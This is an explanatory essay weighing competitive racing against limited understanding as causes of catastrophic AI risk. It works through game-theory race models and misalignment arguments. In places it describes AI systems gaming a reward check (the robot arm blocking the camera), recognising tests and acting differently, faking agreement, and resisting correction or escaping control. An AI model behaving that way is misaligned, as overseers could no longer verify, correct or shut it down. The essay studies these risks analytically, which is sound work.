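# Competitive racing and limited understanding as sources of catastrophic AI risk: which is the greater danger

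## What the two dangers are, and what it means to rank them

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or the collapse of civilisation. People who take this risk seriously disagree about its main source. Some point to competitive racing, because companies and states gain from reaching a level of AI capability before their rivals and so have reason to hurry. Others point to limited understanding, because developers cannot explain, predict or verify what an advanced AI system will do and why, and going slower would not by itself change that. The disagreement matters because a government or donor may have to choose whether to first back a treaty that slows everyone down or research into how the systems work.

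Writers define "catastrophe" differently. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use the word for harm that reaches roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and reserve "existential" for harm that permits no recovery. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, consider only human extinction, partly because people can agree on what it means. Readers should therefore check which outcomes each author's probability covers before comparing them.

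### How developers make a large model

Programmers write ordinary software as instructions, so when a program misbehaves, someone can look for the faulty line. A large AI model's behaviour does not come from instructions written this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the stages by which developers produce such a model.

The model is a network of simple processing units in layers. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight. Developers collect and clean a very large body of text, images or audio, and then begin pre-training. The network processes billions or trillions of examples, and whenever its output is wrong, such as when it predicts the wrong next word, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make that kind of error less likely. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.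 The resulting model has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any particular task, so developers specialise it in post-training. They train it further on examples they have chosen and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, based on human preferences or an automatic check of a maths answer or a piece of code. Many recent models also learn to write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text is called a chain of thought, and people or other models can read it.

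People make choices about the data, the network's design and what to reward, but they do not choose the individual weights, which produce the model's behaviour. An engineer who wants a model not to deceive its users cannot write a rule and know that the network will follow it. The engineer rewards outputs that look honest, and then has to find out what the network learned.

An AI system may learn to pursue goals its developers did not intend, a problem called misalignment. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a robot arm that researchers were training to grasp a ball. They judged its success through a single camera, and the arm learned to put its hand between the lens and the ball, which looked like a grasp from that angle. This case was harmless, and anyone could diagnose it by walking round the table. There may be no such simple check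 for a system that writes software or runs for days on its own.

Developers have ways to examine their models. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Behavioural tests record what a model does in many situations, but the model may recognise that it is being tested. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, makes the results weaker evidence about real use, and Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. The most demanding use of all this evidence is a safety case, which is a documented argument, open to outside review, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

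Explaining, predicting and verifying are separate achievements. Sailors had usable tide tables long before anyone could explain tides, and a developer might likewise forecast a model's ordinary behavior quite well without knowing the mechanism. Such forecasts are least reliable in conditions unlike those already observed, and a system more capable than any before it is likely to create such conditions. Critch and Krueger use "comprehension" to mean the human ability to understand both how a system works and what it will do. Limited understanding is a shortfall in either, and it comes in degrees.

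### What turns competition into a race

Many industries compete hard without becoming lethal. Grey and Segerie give the example of drug companies, which gain much from reaching the market early but seldom compete by cutting safety, because regulators require trials before sale and a harmful product brings ruinous lawsuits. Frontier developers, the companies or state projects training the most capable AI models of their time, faced few comparable checks when Grey and Segerie wrote in 2025.

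Racing gives developers a reason to cut back on safety only if safety slows them down. The amount of progress a developer gives up for a given gain in safety is the safety-speed trade-off, which researchers also call the alignment tax. The trade-off is more dangerous because developers ignore the part of the danger from their own speed that falls on everyone else, which Gan (2026) calls the hazard externality in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's model, a developer with two rivals counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds, even before losses to outsiders are included. Wanting to win is a separate motive, since a developer indifferent to beating anyone could still go too fast if it gained from arriving early and others carried most of the risk.

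A developer that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, so proposals to slow the race usually involve a common rule, a limit on the pace of development that applies to every developer at once. The benefit of a slower pace depends on what Gan calls the safety yield, the safety knowledge gained per month of safety research. Slowing the race gives researchers more months, and the yield determines how much they learn in that time, so neither danger can be measured in complete isolation from the other.

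### Causes of different kinds

Competitive racing is a situation developers are in, while limited understanding is a gap in their knowledge of the systems they are building. In attempts to classify AI risks, it has been hard to put the two on one list.

Critch and Krueger are concerned with "prepotent" AI, a system or technology whose deployment would transform the human habitat in a way that humanity could neither stop nor reverse. They call such a system misaligned if humanity could not survive it. They then sort the direct routes to disaster by whether a single team was responsible, whether it saw how powerful the system was, whether it saw that the system was misaligned, and whether it permitted the deployment. In one of these routes, unrecognised misalignment, a team knows its system is very powerful, means to do good with it, and overestimates how well it is aligned.

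Development races appear one level further back, among the "hazardous social conditions". In this account, competing teams divert resources from safety to capability, even when every team knows that alignment is hard. This raises the probability of the direct failures, including unrecognised misalignment. The diagram therefore places limited understanding one causal step from extinction and races two steps away.

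The number of steps between a danger and a catastrophe does not show how great the danger is. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) treats diet as a risk factor for stroke that acts partly through blood pressure, but this alone does not mean that diet matters less. The race also acts in ways other than keeping developers ignorant. Critch and Krueger add that security is harder to put in place in a hurry, so a dangerous system may escape or fall into other hands. They also say that a military group desperate to defeat its competitors might knowingly deploy such a system, in which case nobody need have misjudged it.

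Hendrycks and colleagues list the two dangers side by side among four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, AI race, organisational risks and rogue AI. They label the causes intentional, environmental or structural, accidental, and internal, respectively. Their "AI race" includes not only the contest to build the best model first but also armies that hand decisions to autonomous weapons and firms that replace workers with machines to keep up with rivals. Rogue AI covers systems that escape human control, a problem they regard as inherent in the technology and as needing a larger proportion of technical work than the other three. The list shows no causal links between the four, but they describe such links when they discuss how the risks connect: a corporate race speeds up development, which leaves less time to learn how to control the models and so makes a loss of control more likely.

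Grey and Segerie's more recent classification splits limited understanding in two. They treat misalignment as a core category of risk, but they group unpredictability with race dynamics as an "amplifier" that worsens every category. By unpredictability they mean the tendency of capabilities to arrive sooner than experts expected.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database that now holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents, classifies risks by whether humans or AI systems cause them. About a fifth of the risks coded fit neither category, because the cause was unclear or lay in the interaction between people and machines. The paper notes that existing frameworks rarely theorise such interactions explicitly. Taxonomies help readers see how the two dangers connect, but not which is greater.

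### Four things "greater danger" can mean

Someone who calls the race the greater danger might be making any of four claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

The claim that racing is the greater danger may mean that it accounts for a larger share of the risk the world faces now than limited understanding does. Shares have to add up to the whole, so this reading needs a rule for dividing the risk that both causes produce together. The claim may instead mean that the risk would fall further if the race disappeared than if the ignorance did. These reductions don't have to add up to the total risk, so one person can be right that ending the race would greatly reduce the risk, and another can be right that ending the ignorance would too.

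A donor or a minister is more likely to care about where one more year of skilled work, or one more million dollars, would reduce the risk most. A cause can be enormous but impossible to reduce, in which case the extra money should go elsewhere. The last way to rank the two dangers is by sufficiency, meaning whether one could cause catastrophe without the other.

A house fire shows how these ways of ranking causes can give different results. The fire needs both oxygen and a spark, and neither is sufficient alone. Removing either would prevent the fire, so they rank equally by that test. The spark ranks higher as a target for effort, because a household can do little about oxygen. The share of the fire due to oxygen can be assigned only by convention.

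### An invented example

The following figures come from no study. They exist only to show the arithmetic. Suppose the chance of catastrophe depends on the two causes like this:

| | Race | No race |
|---|---|---|
| Limited understanding | 40% | 10% |
| Full understanding | 8% | 2% |

The world is in the top left cell. An advocate of slowing down observes that ending the race would bring the risk from 40% to 10%, a saving of 30 percentage points, or three quarters of all the risk there is. An advocate of research observes that full understanding would bring it from 40% to 8%, which saves 32 points, or four fifths. Both are correct, and together they have explained 155% of the risk. (*Attributing the burden of cancer at work* has a warning for epidemiologists about the same thing: shares computed one cause at a time can sum to more than 1.)

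Each advocate can also make the other's danger look small by assuming that their own is removed first. If developers already have full understanding, ending the race lowers the risk by only 6 points, from 8% to 2%. If the race has already ended, full understanding lowers it by only 8 points, from 10% to 2%. Whichever change comes first has a larger effect, 30 points for ending the race or 32 for full understanding.

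The gap exists because the two causes overlap. Of the 40 points, 2 remain whatever anyone does, 6 depend on the race alone, and 8 depend on limited understanding alone. The other 24 need both causes, so removing either one eliminates them, and they count toward whichever cause is removed first.

Epidemiologists have a formula for this. Ferguson and colleagues trace it to Eide and Gefeller, who in 1995 defined the sequential attributable fraction of a cause:

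(risk after removing the earlier causes − risk after removing this one too) ÷ present risk

For the race this gives (40 − 10) ÷ 40, or 75%, if it goes first, and (8 − 2) ÷ 40, or 15%, if it goes second. Limited understanding gets 80% if it goes first and 20% if it goes second, so the total is 95% in either order. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* gives a medical example in which smoking accounted for 41.2% of chronic cough, and smoking and workplace dust together accounted for 51.2%, which leaves 10.0% for dust when it comes second.

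Eide and Gefeller dealt with this by averaging over every possible order. Here there are two orders, and the averages are 18 points for the race and 20 for limited understanding, which is the same as splitting the disputed 24 points equally. Gan, whose model separates the commercial contest from the hazard externality, also reports both orders and their average. Averaging favours neither source, but it is a bookkeeping rule and does not show that the race really accounts for exactly 18 points of the danger.

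In the table, removing limited understanding lowers the risk by 2 points more than removing the race does, whether each cause is removed first (32 points against 30) or second (8 against 6). The gap is the same because, with two causes that are each either wholly present or wholly absent, it always equals the difference between the two mixed cells, which are 10% for limited understanding without a race and 8% for a race without limited understanding. Order changes how large each cause's effect appears, but it can reverse the ranking only if one side removes its own cause first and the other's second. With three or more causes, the ranking may depend on order even when the causes are compared at the same position. The mixed cells also show whether each cause is sufficient. In the example both are, since 10% and 8% each exceed the 2% that remains with neither.

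The comparison therefore depends on what the "no race" column means, and it can be read in at least two ways. Ferguson and colleagues point out that causes affect one another, so an intervention on diet also changes how many people have high blood pressure, and calculations that ignore this can give biased shares. Ending a race gives developers more time, and they would presumably spend some of it learning how their systems work. Suppose the fall in risk from 40% to 10% includes the effect of that learning, and that the risk would fall only to 25% if understanding stayed at its present level. The last 15 points are then as much a benefit of understanding as of slowing down. If the cell contains 25% instead of 10%, the lead of limited understanding grows from 2 points to 17.

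"Removed" can also mean either that the cause was never present, which is how epidemiologists use it, or that the cause was present and then stopped. Only the second is still possible for racing, and a world that stopped racing in late 2026 would still have the powerful models already built.

The table leaves out how hard each cause is to remove. If a fixed budget could buy either a one in ten chance of ending the race or a one in twenty chance of full understanding, the first would reduce the expected risk by 3 points and the second by 1.6. The race would then be the better target, although it is the slightly smaller danger by every other measure. If the odds were swapped, working on understanding would reduce the risk by 3.2 points and working on the race by 1.5. When two causes are this close in size, the priority depends almost entirely on how likely each remedy is to work.

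## How a race could cause catastrophe even among developers who know how to build safely

In the last section's invented table, a race among developers with full understanding still carried an 8% chance of catastrophe. The real figure may be much lower, because people who know how to build a safe system usually have good reason to want one. Economists, political scientists and philosophers have written several small mathematical models of when such people would build an unsafe system anyway. Competitors in these models can make their systems safer by accepting a delay, so the models can show how much harm the race itself causes.

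### Teams that could choose to be safe

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that much of the later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, with every value between 0 and a maximum µ equally likely. It then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions have no effect because nobody switches on their systems.

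A team that drops all its precautions adds one point to its score, so µ measures how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 10, two teams will typically be a few points apart, and skipping precautions will rarely change who wins. If µ is 0.1, almost any team can win by skipping enough of them.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. With *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and with *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. They look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

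### When everyone can see who is ahead

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by *D*. The leader chooses safety *s*. To overtake, the follower must set its own safety just below *s* − *D*. It would then win with a system that works with probability of almost *s* − *D*, so that is also its payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is the better option when

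*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

A leader that chooses more safety than *D*/*e* will therefore lose the race, and choosing less adds risk without helping it win. The leader settles on *D*/*e*, or on full safety if its lead is at least *e*.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower's payoff is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it lets the leader win. To overtake, it would have to lower its own safety to 0.2, which would give it no higher payoff. If the leader had chosen 0.6, the follower could have won with a safety level just under 0.4. Its payoff would then have been just under 0.4, compared with 0.3 for letting the leader win.

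Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula but state the follower's reasoning in a sentence, without the algebra. In this example, any safety level for the leader between 0.2 and 0.4 also fits the definition of an equilibrium, but the lower ones require the follower to threaten a level of recklessness at which it would regret winning. The 60% danger is therefore the lowest of any equilibrium here.

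Both teams know how to build a safe AI, and both would be better off if the leader did so. The leader's payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1, and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.5. But if the leader chose full safety, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.8 and get almost 0.8 instead of 0.5. The leader cuts its precautions because the follower has no way to promise not to do this.

### Why knowing more about rivals can raise the danger

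The paper compares this case with one where each team knows only its own capability and another where teams don't even know their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that the last case was close to the truth, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build.

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, has to choose one safety level, *s*, for every contest it might be in. Cutting safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also makes its system riskier in the 1/*n* of cases that it would have won anyway, where *n* is the number of teams. The gain and the added risk balance when *s* = µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. A team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), with the same maximum.

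The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for some sample values:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, µ = 2, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the first row, two ignorant teams both take full precautions, because cutting precautions would change the result only if the race happened to be close. Once the teams can see each other, the leader has to cut its precautions whenever its lead is smaller than 1, which happens in three quarters of cases. In the remaining quarter, the leader knows it is far enough ahead to take full precautions, but it would have taken them anyway, so the information only reduces safety.

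Total ignorance is never more dangerous than the other two cases, but which of those two is more dangerous can vary, as the third row shows. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, so a disaster can happen only if a weak team wins. That requires every team to be weak, which quickly becomes unlikely as µ grows. Adding competitors usually increases the danger, but here it can reduce it. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 6, the chance of disaster is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because five teams are less likely to all be weak.

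This does not make secrecy a good policy in general. The model covers only information about capability, and its teams cannot inspect each other's precautions or enforce an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement would need.

### States that can wait

Armstrong's teams choose once, but in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) about races between states, two rivals choose again in every period. Each state's knowledge of the technology has three levels, and in each period it has a fixed chance of moving up one level. A state can deploy the most powerful version it is able to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both sides. A state at the third level has mastered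 the technology and can deploy it with no risk of disaster. The model assumes that a disaster is always worse for a state than losing.

In the model, the safety-speed trade-off is therefore a choice between acting now and waiting to learn. If enmity is low enough, both states can wait for mastery and the chance of disaster is zero. Higher enmity never lowers the risk, and enmity is the only factor whose effect doesn't depend on the others.

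Stafford and colleagues found that a state that has fallen behind in a race can be more dangerous than one that is level with its rival. While it is behind, it has to gamble on its most advanced technology, but if it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. It will gamble only if losing would hurt a great deal and its inferior technology has a decent chance of winning, because a state that is hopelessly behind gives up. The leader may respond to this risk by deploying early as well, partly to end the race before the other side causes a disaster. In Armstrong's public race, by contrast, the danger is greatest in a dead heat, because the leader's safety falls to zero along with its lead.

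Safety improvements can also backfire. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the chance of disaster per attempt is below about 17%. Above about 20%, there is an equilibrium in which neither state deploys anything while one is ahead, and both use only the weaker version if they draw level. An advance that lowers the chance per attempt from just above 20% to just below 17% can therefore raise the total chance of disaster, because both states start deploying the powerful version they had been avoiding. This matters less between bitter enemies, who are more willing to deploy that version anyway. These results come from the safest equilibrium for each set of parameter values, which real states might not reach.

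### More companies with the same resources

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, studied companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed. One reason is that a company's safety spending matters only if that company wins, which is less likely with more rivals. As a result, AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

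Companies keep racing above a critical market size even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained why in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the University of Chicago's article about the paper. A catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This could explain why executives who warn about AI also spend billions building it, and why some of them ask for regulation, since a common rule would relieve each of them of the pressure to keep up.

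Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety reverses at the same critical industry size. With few companies, more resources can make AGI safer, since each company has enough to spend on both speed and safety. A limit on computing power might therefore improve safety when many companies are competing but reduce it when only a few are.

The model also implies that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its rivals' best response is to slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. This contradicts the common view that it is pointless for one company to slow down alone. But it is hard to make such a commitment convincing, because the company will still be tempted to speed up later.

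### When a shared disaster deters nobody

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that the prospect of a catastrophe, however large, may not frighten two competing sides into stopping if both would suffer it equally.

Two states are deciding whether to deploy AGI. Deployment costs *I*. With probability *p* the system is safe and the state that deployed it wins a prize *V*. Otherwise there is ruin, which costs each side *R*. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

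- for the state that deploys first, *pV* − (1 − *p*)*R* − *I*
- for the state that comes second, −(1 − *p*)*R*

The ruin term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares going first with coming second. Suppose *p* is 0.8, the prize is worth 10, ruin is worth −100 and deployment is worth −1. Going first is worth 8 − 20 − 1 = −13, and coming second is worth −20. A state would rather go first, even though its expected payoff is negative. If ruin is worth −1,000 instead, the payoffs are −193 and −200, and going first is still better by 7.

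With these values, a state wants to go first if the prize exceeds 1.25, whatever the cost of ruin. Deployment is worthwhile in itself only if the prize exceeds 26.25 when ruin costs 100, or 251.25 when it costs 1,000. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". It widens as the cost of ruin increases, because only the second threshold rises.

In nuclear deterrence, a state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to hold back. In Tan's race, by contrast, a state that holds back is still ruined if its rival's system proves unsafe. Each state may also believe that it is the more careful one. If a state thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, counting ruin as a loss of 100 adds 10 to the value of going first. A frightening accident could then speed up the race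 by convincing each side that it must not let the other win.

The argument's weak point is that it compares only going first with coming second, and in both cases somebody deploys now. If neither state deploys, neither loses anything, and 0 is much better than −13. A state that trusted its rival to hold back would therefore hold back too. Tan discusses a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that found this kind of stable restraint when the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas once a race is under way each side has to assume that the other will go ahead. That may be true of some races, but it is an assumption about what rivals believe and doesn't follow from the cancellation.

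### When self-interest favours stopping

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, include the option to pause, which Tan leaves out. (Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.) In their model, two states each choose whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant work. A state that races has a safety level of 0.85, so its system has a 15% chance of causing catastrophe if it wins. A state that pauses is slower but can still win, and its safety level is 1, so its system would carry no such risk.

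Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. A catastrophe is worth −*C* to both sides, so *C* = 2 means that it is twice as bad as a safe victory is good. Another parameter, σ, sets how much an advantage in speed or capability affects who wins. When σ is small, the faster side nearly always wins. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but one side always wins in their equations, so σ actually measures how hard the winner is to predict.

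For two equally capable states, the formulas in the appendix give these thresholds:

| | A mutual pause is stable if *C* is above | Pausing is best whatever the rival does if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first row, each state races no matter what the other does if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Above 8.9 times, each state pauses no matter what. In between, each state wants to do whatever its rival does, so the outcome depends on trust. At moderate values of *C*, most of the cases in which a moratorium serves both states' interests fall in this middle range, and in those cases the moratorium needs some way to reassure each state that the other will pause.

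Both states would suffer the catastrophe in this model too, but its harm still matters when a state chooses between racing and pausing, because pausing makes the catastrophe less likely. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If one pauses, the racer wins about 82% of the time, so the chance falls to about 12%. If both pause, it is zero. Whether a shared disaster deters a state depends less on how bad the disaster is than on whether the state's own restraint would make it less likely. Tan's comparison holds the probability of disaster fixed.

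Unequal states are harder to restrain. Suppose one is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice, with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1. When *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races, because the laggard has a better chance of overtaking while the leader pauses. Stafford and colleagues derive a similar result, the frustrated laggard, in a different way.

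Roussel and colleagues argue that governments now rate *C* higher than they used to. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew over 30,000 signatures, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park later that year, and the safety institutes that several governments have since set up. This shows growing concern, but *C* is weighed against the value of winning, which governments may also now rate higher. Tan notes that competition between the United States and China intensified in 2024 and 2025, just as experts gave their loudest warnings.

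### Katja Grace's objection

Katja Grace, who has led a large survey of AI researchers, published "AI is not an arms race" in *Time* in 2023. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites it for the danger that humanity could lose control of AI altogether. A country that wins a classic arms race can decide how to use its weapons. But if an AI race produces a system that nobody controls, finishing first is worth no more than finishing second, so there is little reason to hurry.

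In Roussel's terms, AI is a classic arms race only when *C* is low enough that racing is the best choice whatever the rival does. Anyone who expects a loss of control to be very harmful should think the world is in one of the other two situations. In those situations, calling AI an arms race could do damage by persuading each side that the other is certain to race.

But the objection depends largely on limited understanding, since it is strongest when even a careful winner would probably lose control of the system. Developers who know how to build safely could expect to keep what they win if they take enough care, so their contest would be more like an ordinary arms race than the present one is. Better understanding would make the technology safer to build, but also make winning the race more attractive.

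### The price of safety

All five models assume that competitors can achieve enough safety and know roughly what they must give up for it. Armstrong's teams give up one point of score for each point of safety, and any of them can choose complete safety. Stafford's states can wait for the third level of knowledge. In Tan's model, the chance of a safe system approaches certainty as research time increases, and in Roussel's, a pause removes the risk completely. In the Chicago model, spending on safety reliably lowers the risk. This assumption excludes limited understanding, so it is the one to test before applying any of these results to real developers.

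In the earlier example from Armstrong's model, the leader chose a safety level of 0.4, which left a 60% chance of disaster. If no amount of care could raise safety above 0.7, the leader would still choose 0.4, but 30 percentage points of that risk would remain even without a rival. With a lead of 0.4 instead of 0.2, the leader would choose the maximum of 0.7, and the race would add nothing to the remaining 30% risk.

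A moratorium also becomes less valuable. If a pause could raise safety only to 0.9 in Roussel's model, the threshold for a stable mutual pause between equal states would rise from 1.6 to about 2.5 (with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1). Even if both states kept to the pause, a tenth of such contests would end in catastrophe.

However, developers have an incentive to cut corners even if perfect safety is unattainable. Stafford and colleagues got largely similar results from a version of their model in which the third level of knowledge was no safer than the others. But that version gives no reason to expect that ending the race would end the danger.

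Developers may also misjudge the risk they are taking. A team that thinks its safety level is 0.4 when it is really 0.2 will make the same choice as if it were right, but face an 80% chance of disaster instead of 60%. At least one of Tan's two rivals must be wrong, since each believes it is more careful than the other.

The assumption can fail in the other direction if building safely slows developers only slightly. When µ is large in Armstrong's model, cutting corners improves a developer's chance of winning so little that hardly anyone does it, and the danger of the race almost vanishes. None of the five models establishes how much slower it is to build safely. Their numbers are illustrative, and even the 15% risk that Roussel and colleagues use is a loose reading of surveys in which researchers were asked about bad outcomes in general. Whether companies have given up safety for speed in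 practice is a separate question with its own evidence.

### War and domination with systems that work

A race could cause great harm even with AI systems that do exactly what their owners want. Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of a race between the United States and China: being overtaken by the rival, going to war, and losing control of AI. The first two could happen without anyone misunderstanding their own technology.

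If one state appeared close to superintelligence, its rival might start a war for fear of being permanently at its mercy. The new system might find and destroy the rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run an impenetrable missile defence, and either would make the rival's nuclear deterrent useless. States have started preventive wars over smaller shifts in power. The rival might attack data centres, or take greater risks in a crisis over Taiwan, where a large share of the world's advanced chips are made.

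Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt this. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late, and it is hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. But even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a state quick to fire in a crisis. And the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war over missiles in Cuba.

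Some of their other routes to war do depend on limited understanding. They worry that military AI may miss things that people would grasp intuitively, that an enemy could manipulate it, and that current tests measure its abilities badly. Full understanding would remove much of this danger. But states would still feel pressure to automate decisions once their rivals had, and automation leaves people less time to think in a crisis. States also still wouldn't know what their rivals have. AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states could each understand their own systems perfectly and still both expect to win.

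Better understanding could in one respect make war more likely. Rendall and colleagues think a preventive attack would be especially likely if the other side's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly, and that present complacency may lower the risk. A rival that knows a system will work has a clearer reason to stop it than one that suspects it will fail. Armstrong's teams also became more dangerous when they learned more about each other, although they responded by cutting precautions rather than by attacking.

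The other danger is that someone wins the race. A state with an obedient superintelligence and no rival of equal power could dominate every other country, perhaps permanently. Rendall and colleagues expect governments to want AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's. They add that competition favours whoever puts power first, and that this could end in catastrophe even if the systems are aligned. Some people doubt that such a lead would last, since spies might steal the technology.

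Whether domination counts as a catastrophe depends on the definition. A nuclear war clearly counts because of the number of deaths. A permanent world dictatorship might kill few people and would leave some humans in control, so it is not a "permanent loss of human control" in the strict sense, but it is in the broader sense that humanity as a whole could no longer choose its future. Domination is also less closely tied to racing than war is, because a single state or company with no competitor could take the same power if it built such a system, though it would not have the excuse that a rival was about to do it first.

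## How limited understanding could cause catastrophe without a race

In the last section's models, careful developers can make AI safer by taking more time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think that nobody yet knows how to build a safe superintelligence at any speed, so a cautious developer with no rivals would fail in much the same way as a hurried one. If they are right, limited understanding could cause a catastrophe even without competition.

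Yudkowsky made an early version of this case in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a book chapter he drafted in 2006 and Oxford University Press published in 2008. He and Soares made a starker version in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement.

### From training to disaster

Training selects for behaviour and does not install a goal that anyone chose. Several goals could produce the same good behaviour on the training examples, and the differences between them might show only when circumstances change.

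Yudkowsky calls it a technical failure when a system does not work as its makers think it does. In his example, a network learns to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones, and its makers use it to reward a more powerful AI for making people happy. At first the AI can produce smiles only by doing what people want. Once it can remake its surroundings, it may find that tiny pictures of smiling faces earn the same reward, and fill the galaxy with them. Yudkowsky was answering a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, who replied that the comparison did not hold for reinforcement learning in general. Hibbard had by then suggested that people's expressions of agreement should correct the AI's idea of happiness, which is closer to how developers train models today. Yudkowsky answered that an AI could fake agreement too.

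Developers could discard the bad models if they could look inside and see which goal each one had learned, but Yudkowsky and Soares think they cannot. In *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, a page of the supplement, they compare AI engineers unfavourably with the operators at Chernobyl, who neglected careful safety manuals for a reactor that physicists understood in theory. AI engineers have no such manuals, because nobody understands the internals of a model well enough to write them. How much developers can see is an empirical question, but the argument requires only that they cannot see enough to be sure which goal a model has learned.

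Testing might not make up for limited understanding, because a system can pass its developers' tests and still fail elsewhere. Yudkowsky tells a story, which he admits may be apocryphal, about a network that the US Army wanted for spotting camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 200 photographs, half of them with tanks, and trained the network on 100. It classified the other 100 perfectly, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The photographers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

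The researchers had followed good practice by holding back half of their photographs for testing, but those photographs had the same flaw as the rest. Tests of advanced AI have an equivalent flaw, because developers can safely test a system only while people can still correct it or switch it off. Such tests give no direct evidence of what the system would do once people had lost that ability.

In most engineering, someone would fix the fault afterwards, but Yudkowsky argues that an AI smarter than its makers may resist correction and would probably succeed. He and Soares add that a problem of this kind would normally take a lot of trial and error to solve, and that here the first serious error could leave no chance to try again.

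His chapter also describes the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in a Chicago squash court in 1942. Yudkowsky uses it to show that steady additions of material can lead to a sudden change. The reactor was also a dangerous machine that worked at the first attempt because its builders had a theory. Fermi had calculated that the pile would sustain a reaction between its 56th and 57th layers, so when the crew finished the 57th, they padlocked the control rods in place for the night. Without that calculation, a crew adding layers to see what happened would have had no reason to stop there.

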